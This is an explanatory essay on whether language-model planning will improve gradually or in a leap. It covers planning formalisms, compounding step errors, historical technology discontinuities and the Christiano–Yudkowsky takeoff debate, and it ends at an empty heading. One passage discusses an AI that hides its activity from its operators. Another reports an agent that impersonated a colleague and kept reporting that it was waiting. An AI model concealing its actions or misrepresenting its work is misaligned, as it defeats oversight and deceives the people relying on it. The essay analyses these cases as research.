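# Will AI planning ability improve gradually with scale, or by a qualitative leap?

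## What would count as a qualitative leap in planning?

Planning, in artificial intelligence, means choosing a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to a goal, before or while acting. Computer scientists have written planning programs for decades, and these work well on narrow, well-specified problems. The AI systems most people now use are language models, networks that learn from text, and for several years they planned badly. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) describes influential studies in which language models could not reliably solve even simple planning tasks, and reports that the newest models compete with the best conventional programs.

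Researchers disagree about what that history implies. Some expect the remaining weaknesses to fade, like the earlier ones, as developers train larger models on more data. Others think today's systems are missing one particular ability or method, and that planning will improve abruptly once somebody supplies it. Both camps talk about a "qualitative leap", but they often mean different things by it.

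### Making a plan and carrying it out

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of booking a flight to separate planning from execution. Planning is deciding what to do and in what order. Here, the plan is to look up each flight's times, baggage rules and reviews, subtract any discount, then choose a flight based on price and journey length. Execution is doing those things, and a traveller with a sensible plan can still make a mistake in carrying it out, such as booking the wrong date.

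To check plans automatically, researchers write problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal notation for states, actions and goals. A PDDL problem has two files. The domain file lists the kinds of object, the relations that can hold between them and the available actions; the task file lists the particular objects, the starting state and the goal. Suppose that a truck and a package are both in Paris, that a road connects Paris to London, and that the goal is to have the package in London. The domain offers three actions: load, drive and unload. In PDDL, loading looks roughly like this:

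```
(:action load
  :parameters (?p - package ?t - truck ?c - city)
  :precondition (and (at ?p ?c) (at ?t ?c))
  :effect (and (in ?p ?t) (not (at ?p ?c))))
```

The terms with question marks are blanks for a package, a truck and a city. The precondition requires the package and the truck to be in the same city. The effect puts the package in the truck and removes it from the city. *PlanBench* (2022), a common set of planning tests for language models, states the same rule in plain English. One plan that works is to load the package, drive to London and unload it. Swapping the first two steps makes the plan fail, because the truck is then in London while the package is still in Paris. Small additions to the rules lengthen the plan. For example, *ActionReasoningBench* (2024), a set of test questions about actions and their effects, includes a version of the delivery problem in which trucks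 have drivers who must climb in and out.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) gives a general definition of a planning task. A task consists of a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a starting state *s*₀, a set of goal states *G*, and a function γ, where γ(*s*, *a*) is the state that results from taking action *a* in state *s*. If the rules forbid *a* in *s*, γ(*s*, *a*) is undefined. A plan *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ is valid when every action is allowed in the state where it occurs and the final state belongs to *G*. A computer can check both conditions, so validity does not depend on whether the plan looks clever. A classical planner is a conventional search program that finds such plans. Corrêa and colleagues accept any valid plan, even if it is longer than necessary, because finding the shortest one is a harder problem.

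A model can fail to carry out a plan even when the plan is perfect. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number beside each, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. The prompt contained the plan and all the necessary knowledge. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But when the models had to answer directly, even the best, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, was making errors in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. Models that reasoned in writing first did far better, and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

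Agents, models that act through software, also depart from their own plans. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026), three models each wrote a plan and then acted in a standard loop of reasoning and acting. They completed the declared steps in order, with extra actions allowed in between, in 12% to 68% of runs, depending on the model and the kind of task. The rate fell as plans grew longer. On simulated household tasks, success rose from 48% to 92% when the surrounding software enforced the plan's structure. Some of that gain may not come from the enforcement, because one of the enforcing programs also tries several plans and keeps the best run.

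Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found a related gap in four older models without reasoning training. The best set-up for producing a whole plan in advance solved 77.5% of the solvable tasks, while the best set-up for acting step by step, where one illegal action ended the attempt, solved 40%. The environment did not force that drop, because an agent could always have worked out the full plan first and then followed it. So a low score on a long task may come from a bad plan or from bad execution of a good one, and a sudden rise in the score could come from an improvement in either.

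### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, a very long calculation whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers first train it to predict text. Over trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly so that the actual next token would have received a higher probability. Developers don't write in any rules for planning, so whatever planning ability the network has at this stage presumably developed because representing which steps lead where helps it predict recipes, travel advice and computer code.

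Scale means the computing power, data and model size that go into training, measured in arithmetic operations, tokens and parameters respectively. Developers tend to raise all three together, because a bigger network trained on too little text wastes much of its capacity. People who predict that scale will fix planning expect that more of these inputs, with much the same methods, will be enough.

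A network trained only to predict text may respond to a question with five more questions, because that is how an exam paper would continue. Instruction training is further training that teaches it to follow requests. Developers show it examples of good answers. Then, usually, people rate alternative answers from the model, and developers train it towards the kind that people prefer.

That last step is normally a form of reinforcement learning (RL). The model makes an attempt, and a person or a program gives it a score, called a reward, based for example on whether a piece of code passes its tests. Training then makes the choices behind high-scoring attempts more likely. RL doesn't need worked answers, so it can strengthen a route to the goal that no human wrote down. Developers make reasoning models by using RL to train a language model to write out a long chain of thought before it answers.

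Using more computing power for reinforcement learning (RL) counts as scale, but the decision to use RL in the first place was a change of method. This ambiguity causes a lot of confusion, because one person may credit an improvement to scale and another to a new method when both are describing the same training run.

### Three claims under one name

A "qualitative leap" in planning can mean that some score rises much faster than its past trend would suggest. It can also mean that the network starts to compute its plans in a different way, or that people can suddenly hand over work to AI that they could not hand over before.

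An invented parcel company shows how these come apart. Its route-planning model goes through three upgrades.

- After the first, the model's score on the company's test leaps from 20% to 70%. Most of the old plans had failed by one wrong step, and the new version makes slightly fewer slips. It computes routes as before, and staff still check every plan by hand.
- The second upgrade moves the score from 70% to 71%. Engineers who inspect the network find that it used to adapt the most similar past route and now works backwards from the destination. The test routes all resemble past ones, so neither the score nor the staff register much difference.
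- The third adds another three points, right on trend, with no change inside. Those three points happen to take the error rate below that of the human dispatchers. The insurer drops its demand for human checks, and the company closes its night desk.

The first upgrade is a leap only on the measure, the second only in procedure, the third only in practical effect.

One could object that the third case also contains a jump, but in a different measure, the hours of human checking per thousand parcels. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) argues more generally that a new trait important enough to transform the economy should also produce a jump in something people already measured, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. (AI Impacts is a research group that collects evidence on how AI may develop. AGI, artificial general intelligence,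 is AI with roughly human breadth of ability.) That seems right for large effects, but a forecaster who watches only test scores would still be watching the wrong measure.

Forecasters care about the difference because a leap would give less warning, and safety tests and methods that worked before it might not work afterwards. How much would still work depends on the kind of leap. The forum post *takes on takeoff* distinguishes a new kind of cognition that suddenly starts working at scale from more of the same cognition crossing some threshold. It suggests that in the second case, some properties of the system might persist, and safety methods could rely on those.

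### Sizing a jump in years

AI Impacts has a reasonably precise definition of a jump on a measure. An advance counts as a discontinuity if it raises a measure of progress substantially above the level expected from past progress, and its size is the number of years of past progress that would have produced the same gain. AI Impacts gives the example of the best chess program's rating, which jumped in 2007 by a bit over five years of progress at previous rates.

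The calculation, as AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets it out, is:

size of discontinuity = (new value − last value) ÷ previous yearly rate − years since the last value

If a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year, and now reaches 800, the gain of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the five years that passed leaves a discontinuity of 95 years. For a trend that grows by a constant percentage, the calculation uses doublings instead of units. Because the formula subtracts elapsed time, a century without progress followed by a jump worth a century of progress counts as no discontinuity. AI Impacts reports jumps of at least ten years as "substantial" and jumps of at least a hundred as "large". It treats the first rise from zero separately, since any progress is infinitely many times a previous rate of zero.

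By that standard the chess example is too small to report, and estimates of its size vary. A later study, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, puts the jump at four years' worth of progress and dates it to 2008. The ratings came from a Swedish association that played programs against one another. The association moved some programs to faster computers at about the time a stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Other rating lists that kept their old hardware also showed a big jump, so the rise came partly from better software and partly from faster computers.

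Much bigger disagreements can come from the choice of baseline or measure. Suppose developers test a planning model in years 0, 2, 4 and 5. The longest delivery plan it completes in half its attempts has 4, 8, 16 and then 64 steps. On a test of ten-step problems, it scores 20%, 40%, 60% and 85%. On a test of 200-step problems, it scores zero until year 5, when it reaches 10%.

| Measure and baseline | Rate up to year 4 | Gain in year 5 | Discontinuity |
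|---|---|---|---|
| Longest plan, straight-line trend | 3 steps a year | 48 steps, or 16 years' worth | 15 years |
| Longest plan, doubling trend | one doubling every 2 years | 2 doublings, or 4 years' worth | 3 years |
| Ten-step problems solved | 10 points a year | 25 points, or 2.5 years' worth | 1.5 years |
| 200-step problems solved | none | first rise from zero | no finite size |

Every row describes the same model, yet an enthusiast could truthfully report a 15-year discontinuity and a sceptic an 18-month one. Here the doubling trend fits the earlier points exactly, so three years is the fairer figure for plan length. Real data rarely fit a trend so closely. AI Impacts relies on researchers' judgement to choose the trend, and leans towards exponential growth when the case is ambiguous.

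The choice of trend also affects the size and number of jumps found in real cases. AI Impacts' wider historical survey, *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), puts the steamship *Great Eastern* about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which steepens faster. For land speed records, it finds no jump of more than ten years against a single straight line, but four such jumps when the researchers split the history into several lines.

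The ten-year threshold is even harder to apply to planning in language models, because the record is so short. *PlanBench* dates only from 2022, so a jump worth three years of progress would fall well below the threshold and still equal most of the progress measured on that benchmark.

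## Why do some researchers expect a leap and others a gradual rise?

The best-known version of this disagreement is between two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argues for a gradual rise, and Yudkowsky answered the essay section by section when the two debated it in an online chat (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). They were discussing takeoff, the period in which AI goes from having modest effects on the world to transforming it, and said little about planning specifically. But both rely on general claims about how technologies and minds improve, which should apply to planning if they apply to AI at all.

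### A slightly worse version comes first

Christiano's argument runs roughly like this:

1. For most things that people want to build, a slightly worse version is easier to work out than the thing itself.
2. If many people are trying to build it, and the slightly worse version is almost as valuable, somebody will build the worse version first.
3. Many people are trying to make AI useful, and they will spend heavily on it as its value becomes clear.
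4. An AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would still transform the world.
5. So very powerful AI will change the world before anyone has incredibly powerful AI.

If someone eventually builds a model that can plan and run the construction of a hospital, then on this argument an earlier model will be able to do the same for a small clinic, or for a hospital if an engineer corrects the schedule every week. Customers would pay for these weaker models too, so developers have no reason to wait for the full version.

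Even a gradual rise, as Christiano defines it, would be fast by present standards. His test is whether world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blogger's summary of the debate, puts the present doubling time at about 25 years. Growth would therefore rise from just under 3% a year to about 19% a year for four years before it reached 100%. According to the same summary, Christiano gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one in three.

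In the 2021 chat he applied the idea to separate kinds of work. He expected AI to become steadily more useful in each, to match human output at some point, and on many tasks to move slowly through the range between poor and excellent human performance. In programming, he expected bad assistants, then slightly less bad ones, and so on.

Christiano said he expected the systems before a world-changing one to be able to do practically the same things, but had no strong view on whether they would contain 90% of its technology. A planning model could therefore start to use a new internal procedure without contradicting his view, provided that the first model to use it was only a little more useful than the models before it.

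Yudkowsky accepts that there is nearly always a slightly worse version, but thinks it often doesn't matter. He points out that no company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has 10% of Amazon's market value, and that no cryptocurrency with most of Bitcoin's ideas handled a tenth as many transactions a year earlier. These examples seem to be weak evidence about ability because they concern market share. A shop slightly worse than Amazon can lose almost all its customers to it while doing the job nearly as well.

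His examples about thresholds in the surroundings are better. An AI that could hide 95% of its activity from its operators would have good reason to behave, because they would catch it, but it would lose that reason if it could hide everything. A small improvement in planning and concealment could therefore produce a large change in behaviour. Regulation can have a similar effect on economic figures. Yudkowsky expects governments to keep many useful but imperfect systems off the market, so that the economy stays on its old trend until AI is powerful enough to get round the rules. The earlier progress would not show up in world output, though someone testing the models might see it clearly.

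### Weaknesses that disappeared with scale

A second argument for gradual progress comes from the record of language models. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, could do little beyond writing mostly grammatical English. Its successors wrote whole essays in many languages, and later models took on much office work. At each stage, the missing abilities seemed different in kind from those the models already had, but more computing power and data supplied many of them. Proponents infer that the weaknesses people now call fundamental will probably be overcome in the same way.

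There are two problems with this. One is selection, because it is easy to list only the weaknesses that went away. A fair test would take lists that critics wrote in advance and count everything on them, including whatever still fails. The other is that scale did not work alone. The transformer, the network design behind these models, was a human invention, and somebody who had asked in 2015 whether language AI lacked an ingredient would have been right to say yes. (Nobody could have named it, which is some comfort to people who can't name the ingredient they think is missing today.)

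Even if the induction holds, more scaling could still produce a jump. GPT-3 differed from GPT-2 mainly in scale, with about a hundred times as many parameters, and Yudkowsky cites that step as a case where many abilities seemed to appear at once. Astral Codex Ten describes the worry that most hundredfold increases might bring modest improvements, and then one might bring a transformation. The record of scaling is therefore evidence against a missing ingredient, but much weaker evidence against a jump in measured ability.

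### From chimpanzees to humans

Yudkowsky's main argument starts from evolution. Its steps are scattered through the chat, but in order they are:

1. Chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain machinery that humans have, and less than 10% of the human effect on the environment.
2. Natural selection adds genes, and not too many of them, so a fairly small change in design separated humans from their chimpanzee-like ancestors.
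3. That change brought competence in a huge number of fields together. Brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals turned out to be capable of nuclear physics.
4. So some designs contain a compact core of general intelligence, and a small addition can complete it.
5. AI developers could complete such a core before weaker AI has had time to transform the economy.
6. If they do, ability will rise abruptly across many fields.

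According to Astral Codex Ten, the steps from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and from chimpanzee to human each involved roughly a fourfold increase in neurons, but only the second produced mathematics and spaceships. That step took about seven million of the roughly 500 million years since complex animals became common. The same fraction of AI history, which the blog dates from 1955, would be about a year. The blog itself calls this comparison forced, and there seems to be little reason to rely on it.

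Christiano replies that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing as chimpanzees, and that inventing technology or doing science contributed little to that. Simple changes that would have made them far better at science could therefore go unused for millions of years. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company with brilliant products but no sales department. When the company finally starts one, sales rise sharply from almost nothing, but only because it had neglected something obvious. AI developers want useful systems, so they should make such improvements as they go along.

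Yudkowsky thinks this explains why evolution took so long but doesn't refute the main point, which is that evolution showed a small change to a brain can bring very broad ability, whatever it was selecting for. He grants that AI may follow a different curve. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters during training, picks up shallow patterns from far more data than any animal sees, and he thought this had made GPT-3 broad without making it deep.

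Later writers have disagreed about which half of Christiano's reply his conclusion depends on. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticises the reply, but the criticism made its author only slightly more inclined to expect a very fast takeoff. *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* led to a discussion of whether humans will keep finding every simple, powerful change to their AI systems. One participant thought this question irrelevant, because the reply depends on what people optimise for, not on how well they do it. Culture did little for an animal's short-term fitness, but it does a great deal for usefulness.

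Developers want models that plan well, so they are unlikely to miss an easy improvement in planning through lack of interest. They may still miss one because they don't know how to achieve it, as happened for several years with early language models.

It is also unclear what the human leap consisted of. AI Impacts notes that humans may owe their success less to better individual minds than to better groups, made possible by innovations such as language. An engineer can design a reactor largely because thousands of other people wrote down what they had learned. Language models train on that written record, so if shared knowledge explains most of the human leap, they have had much of the benefit from the start.

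Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* disputes a related version of the argument. In that version, evolution built the human brain, which learns much faster than evolution does, and AI training will likewise build an inner learner that learns much faster than the training process. Pope denies that human evolution supports this prediction. Human evolution can't establish the prediction alone, because it is a single example that people noticed for its extraordinary outcome. It does show that a leap is possible, but how likely one is in AI depends on whether AI development resembles evolution in the relevant respects, and researchers disagree about that.

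### Machines that need their last part

Some systems do not work until the last necessary part is in place. Yudkowsky's example is an AI system that starts to work only once its builders learn about batch normalisation, a method of rescaling the signals inside a network so that it trains more reliably. He adds that the Wright brothers built prototypes before their first aeroplane, but that these were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower.

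This could apply to planning. Suppose a model needs four abilities to plan well: understanding the present situation, predicting what each action does, comparing alternatives and noticing when it has reached the goal. Suppose also that its chance of success is the product of its reliability at each. If it compares alternatives properly only 1% of the time and the other three abilities work 90% of the time, its chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01, or about 0.7%. If it then improves to comparing alternatives properly 90% of the time, its chance of success rises to about 66%, even though the other three abilities haven't changed.

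The calculation assumes that the weak ability goes from 1% to 90% in one step. If it passed through 20%, 40% and 60% on the way, the success rate would pass through about 15%, 29% and 44%. Parts often improve gradually like this, even when the idea behind them is new in kind. The early steam engines that pumped water out of mines wasted most of their fuel, and engineers spent decades improving them before steam power spread to factories and railways.

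New ideas may start out worse than the methods they later replace, because people have had years to refine the old methods. The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, laid in 1858, took 16 hours to transmit 98 words. It was much faster than a ship for short messages, but Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, calculates that a ship would have been quicker for any message longer than about 1,400 words.

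Christiano answers that individual AI projects suddenly start working all the time when the last missing part is added, but that this seldom happens at the frontier. A student's network may fail completely until someone suggests the right technique. The leading laboratories already know the technique and have made most of the other easy improvements.

Yudkowsky's most precise example is a nuclear chain reaction, which he uses against Christiano's claim that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. A small change in a pile's design can determine whether the reaction dies out or runs away. If each neutron produces an average of *k* neutrons in the next generation, a pile that starts with *N* neutrons has *N* × *k*ⁿ after *n* generations. Starting with 1,000 neutrons, a pile has effectively none after 10,000 generations if *k* is 0.999, but about 22 million if *k* is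 1.001.

Yet measuring the neutron count does provide a warning that a pile is close to a self-sustaining reaction. If an outside source keeps feeding in neutrons, a pile with *k* below 1 multiplies them by 1 ÷ (1 − *k*), which is 10 times at *k* = 0.9, 100 times at 0.99 and 1,000 times at 0.999. The count climbs steeply before that point, while the pile still produces no useful power. Whether researchers would get a similar warning with AI depends on whether they know which quantity to measure.

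AI Impacts is sceptical of the wider idea that intelligence depends on one simple algorithm. Inventors have found many simple things before, yet large jumps have been rare. Discovering such an algorithm might cause a jump, but researchers may already have it in today's neural networks. In that case, the remaining work is mostly improving hardware and adjusting the algorithm, which would traditionally lead people to expect steady progress.

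*AGI is not a milestone*, a more recent essay, goes further than Christiano. It argues that no particular level of ability has special significance and rejects the comparison between AGI and nuclear weapons. It also predicts no immediate effect on the world when AI reaches human-level generality, whereas Christiano expects an upheaval within years.

### How much protection does competition give?

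The case for gradual improvement depends heavily on the premise that many people are already working on the problem. Yudkowsky offers two DeepMind systems, AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2, as counterexamples. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than the trend in earlier programs suggested, and AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins far better than specialists expected, even after they had seen the first AlphaFold. He thinks DeepMind combined many known ideas in a way that nobody else knew how to.

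Christiano attributes AlphaGo's jump to a change in effort, as a large laboratory took over from the individual programmers who had set the previous records. He estimates that the jump was equivalent to a few years of progress, and thinks it would be much harder to repeat in an industry that had already invested trillions of dollars. He was less sure about AlphaFold 2. He guessed that its economic value was small, and said he did not know how many people had been working on the problem.

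He also named conditions that would move him towards Yudkowsky's view. One is a sudden rise in spending, for instance from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. Another is that people refuse for a long time to use AI in AI research, then change their minds. In both cases, people would get several years' worth of gains at once.

Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, are a harder case for him. Researchers had been looking for them since 1911, and physicists thought the accepted theory ruled them out at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1986 a ceramic reached roughly that limit, and in 1987 a related one passed 90 degrees. Capable researchers had missed these ceramics for decades, apparently because competition leads people to the improvements they know how to look for, and most of them were looking at the wrong class of material.

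### What earlier technologies did

AI Impacts tried to find out how often technologies jump. Its researchers collected cases from their own knowledge, online searches and outside suggestions, then looked for historical data on each. Discover magazine reported that they offered $50 to $500 for good examples. The survey covers 21 areas and 38 trends. Because the researchers went looking for jumps, its results give at best a loose upper limit on how often technologies in general jump.

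They found 88 jumps worth at least ten years of earlier progress, 39 of them worth at least a hundred. Many of these came from short or messy trends, where a surprising point may mean little. So the researchers also judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one robust jump of a century or more. Ten events were responsible:

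| Event | What jumped | Approximate size in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | more than 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Ship size | 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
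| George Washington Bridge | Length of span | more than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per weight | 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of crossing, for weapons | 500 |
| Superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

Several of these jumps depended on a threshold in some other quantity. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903 but could not compete for the Atlantic record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. By then they were around four times as fast as the best liners, so the record reflected all their progress in speed since 1903 at once. Grace, who leads AI Impacts, makes a similar point about missiles. A missile that flies unpowered for most of its journey has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean, so the first one to do it was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin. Anyone who had followed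 the trend in rocket speed could have predicted the jump.

Jumps were also much more common in measures of product features, such as the size of a ship. Those 16 trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. Six trends came closer to measuring a product's main purpose, such as the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day. They had two jumps in total, neither equal to a century of progress at the earlier rate. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the earlier trend in energy per weight but not clearly ahead in destruction per dollar.

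AI Impacts has a theoretical explanation for this. If a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets exceeded 500 metres per second, manufacturers would spend up to a hundred times more to reach that speed. Bullet speed might jump, but the extra spending would offset most of the benefit, so value for money would rise more smoothly. This explanation depends on manufacturers seeing the threshold coming, which is roughly what Yudkowsky doubts about AI.

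Jumps also often coincided with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors went from rising by 0.41 degrees a year to rising by 5.7. Grace describes this pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. If the pattern holds, a jump in planning ability would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

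Besides chess, the survey included one other AI trend, the error rate in a yearly image-labeling contest. AlexNet, which made neural networks famous, won that contest in 2012. This trend had no jump equal to ten years of progress either, but that is weak evidence because the contest had only two earlier years of data.

Applying these figures to planning is difficult, partly because the result depends on whether jumps are counted per year or per new record. Large robust jumps occurred about 0.1% of the time per trend per year, which implies a 1% chance over a decade. They also made up 1.4% of new data points, so if ten record-setting models appear in that decade, the chance is about 13%, assuming each record is an independent draw. New records come much faster in AI than they did in shipbuilding, so the yearly rate is probably too low.

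Nuño Sempere made a separate count in *a prior for technological discontinuities* and judged that 12 of 50 technologies had shown a "big" discontinuity. He guessed that a third of those might pass AI Impacts' stricter test, leaving 4 in 50, or 8%. That figure covers a jump at any point in a technology's history, so the chance of one in a particular ability at a particular stage, such as human level, must be lower unless there is a special reason to expect it there.

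AI Impacts reviewed eleven proposed reasons to expect a jump near human-level AI and found none convincing, though it considers the question open. The survey seems to me to suggest that jumps are unusual, and that they are more likely on a narrow test, which resembles a product feature, than in the overall usefulness of a planning system. It doesn't show whether planning is one of the exceptions.

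### What planning data should look like

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding anything to bet on. When they discussed Codex, OpenAI's new programming model, Christiano guessed that its value might start below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky expected jumps in its ability, but said he would have no right to be very surprised if it stagnated for five years, or if it improved sharply within two years and programmers everywhere adopted it.

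Their arguments still imply different patterns in planning. The right-hand column below describes what should happen once somebody completes the core Yudkowsky has in mind.

| What to look at | If progress is gradual | If there is a leap |
|---|---|---|
| Models just before a strong planner | They solve shorter or easier problems, or need some help | They have most of the parts and plan badly |
| The first model to use a new method | Close to the old models, then better year by year | Far ahead from the start |
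| Different kinds of planning | They improve at different rates | Many improve together, including kinds the model never practised |
| Time between poor and expert human level | Years on many tasks | Very short |
| Rival developers | Close behind | Far behind until they learn the method |

A sudden jump in planning ability would be stronger evidence for the leap view than smooth progress would be for the gradual view, because Yudkowsky's view allows years of ordinary progress before the leap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clear jump within five years has a 30% chance if the leap view is right and a 5% chance if the gradual view is right. A jump would multiply the odds in favour of the leap view by six (30 ÷ 5). Five years without one would multiply the odds in favour of the gradual view by only about 1.4 (95 ÷ 70), and four such periods, or twenty years, would multiply them by a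 little over three.

Gradualists have an advantage in hindsight because, as Yudkowsky says, people can nearly always look back and find some quantity that changed smoothly. Forecasters should therefore choose the measure before the results arrive. A sudden rise on one puzzle would be weak evidence against Christiano's view if the model had become only slightly more useful. A sudden rise across many unrelated kinds of planning would be far stronger evidence, if the developer had spent no more than its rivals. If a model improved in small steps until it planned as well as skilled people in fields it never trained on, that would count against Yudkowsky's view, because broad generality would have arrived without a leap.

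## How can steady improvement look like a sudden jump?

A small improvement in accuracy on single steps can greatly raise a model's success rate on a long plan. Suppose a delivery plan has 200 steps, and one wrong step ruins it. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, regardless of what happened on the other steps, it gets all *n* steps right with probability *p*ⁿ. A model with 95% accuracy per step completes the plan about 0.004% of the time. With 99% accuracy it succeeds 13% of the time, and with 99.9% accuracy, 82%.

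The same formula gives the longest plan that a model can complete at a chosen success rate *s*. Setting *p*ⁿ equal to *s* and solving for *n* gives:

*n* = ln(*s*) ÷ ln(*p*)

A model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task, while one with 99.9% accuracy has the same chance of completing a 693-step task. When accuracy is close to 100%, this length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length. Raising accuracy by 0.1 percentage points adds just over a quarter of a step from a starting point of 95%, about eight steps from 99%, and nearly 350 steps from 99.8%.

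People often cite this arithmetic as bad news for language models, because errors compound. Yann LeCun, a well-known critic of these models, made similar assumptions in a 2023 slide deck with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Sinha and colleagues point out that compounding also works in the other direction. Progress on short tasks can appear to fade while the length of task a model can finish grows exponentially.

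### One improvement, three curves

Here is an invented model whose error rate halves every year.

| Year | Accuracy per step | Longest plan completed half the time | Success on a 200-step plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 8 steps | under 0.001% |
| 1 | 96% | 17 steps | 0.03% |
| 2 | 98% | 34 steps | 2% |
| 3 | 99% | 69 steps | 13% |
| 4 | 99.5% | 138 steps | 37% |
| 5 | 99.75% | 277 steps | 61% |
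| 6 | 99.875% | 554 steps | 78% |

Yearly gains in accuracy per step shrink from four points to an eighth of a point, while the longest plan doubles in length every year. Success on the 200-step test stays near zero until year 2, then rises from 2% to 61% in three years. The model works the same way throughout, and by AI Impacts' method there is no discontinuity in plan length, so the rise is at most a leap on one measure. A customer who needs 75% success on 200-step plans would have no use for the model until year 6, and might then hand over a lot of work at once.

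The arithmetic also limits how sharp such a rise can be. Halving a small error rate changes a success rate of *s* to about √*s*. The gain, √*s* − *s*, is largest when the score goes from 25% to 50%, a rise of 25 points. A longer test delays the rise without making it steeper. For a score to go from 5% to 80%, the error rate has to fall by a factor of about 13, which takes nearly four halvings. If a score rises that much between two models released a few months apart, then either accuracy per step improved unusually fast or something other than independent errors was holding the score down.

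### Repairing mistakes

The calculation so far assumes that every error is fatal, but real agents can sometimes notice and fix their mistakes. If an agent makes errors at a rate *e* per step and repairs a share *r* of them without using extra steps, its rate of fatal errors is *e*(1 − *r*), and the task length at which it succeeds half the time is about 0.69 ÷ [*e*(1 − *r*)] steps. With an error rate of 1%, that length is 69 steps if the agent repairs nothing, about 140 if it repairs half its errors, about 690 if it repairs 90%, and about 6,900 if it repairs 99%. As *r* approaches 1, the length grows without limit, even though the agent makes errors at the same rate.

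Whether this would be a leap depends on how *r* rises. If the share of errors that go unrepaired halves every year, the length of task AI can complete doubles every year, and only tests of a fixed length seem to jump. If a new training method raised *r* from zero to 90% at once, the length would rise tenfold, or 3.3 doublings. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues at the research organisation METR, found that the length had been doubling roughly every seven months. At that pace, a tenfold rise equals just under two years of progress, which would be a clear jump in task length but far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

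The agent could also have made a leap in procedure by starting to compare the state it observes with the state its plan predicted. But the formula would be the same if the agent had only become more thorough about checks it already made. The practical effect might be the most abrupt of the three, because people can stop supervising an agent that catches nearly all its own mistakes.

*r* may not get close to 1, because some actions, such as sending a payment, are irreversible. If 5% of an agent's errors are of that kind, *r* can't exceed 95%. However good its checking becomes, an agent with a 1% error rate then can't get past about 1,400 steps at 50% success unless it makes fewer errors.

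Agents also miss mistakes they could have caught. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some files were. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

They also had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. In 72% of these runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on the contradiction, and in the rest, agents acted on it but didn't remove the error. So agents often fail even when the record contains the evidence they need. This doesn't mean that *r* is zero, because a run in which an agent repaired its mistake would usually have succeeded and so would not be in the sample.

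Better models may not repair a larger share of their errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that models do not reliably improve their reasoning when they review it without outside feedback, and can make it worse. It describes an "Error Depth Hypothesis" that stronger models make fewer errors, but the remaining ones are deeper and harder for the model to find. If the error rate fell from 2% to 1% while the repaired share fell from 60% to 20%, the fatal error rate would stay at 0.8% and the model could not complete longer plans than before. However, Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed runs and found that newer models were much better at adapting to mistakes, while older ones tended to repeat the failed action.

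Some recovery can come from the software around the model. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves checkpoints of both the agent's context and its working environment, so the agent can go back and try again with information from the failed attempt. The system had higher success rates than the methods it was compared with. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring an agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 agent failures they examined. In 56, the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again, though a record of the failed attempt might have helped in some of those cases.

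### The same score from different weaknesses

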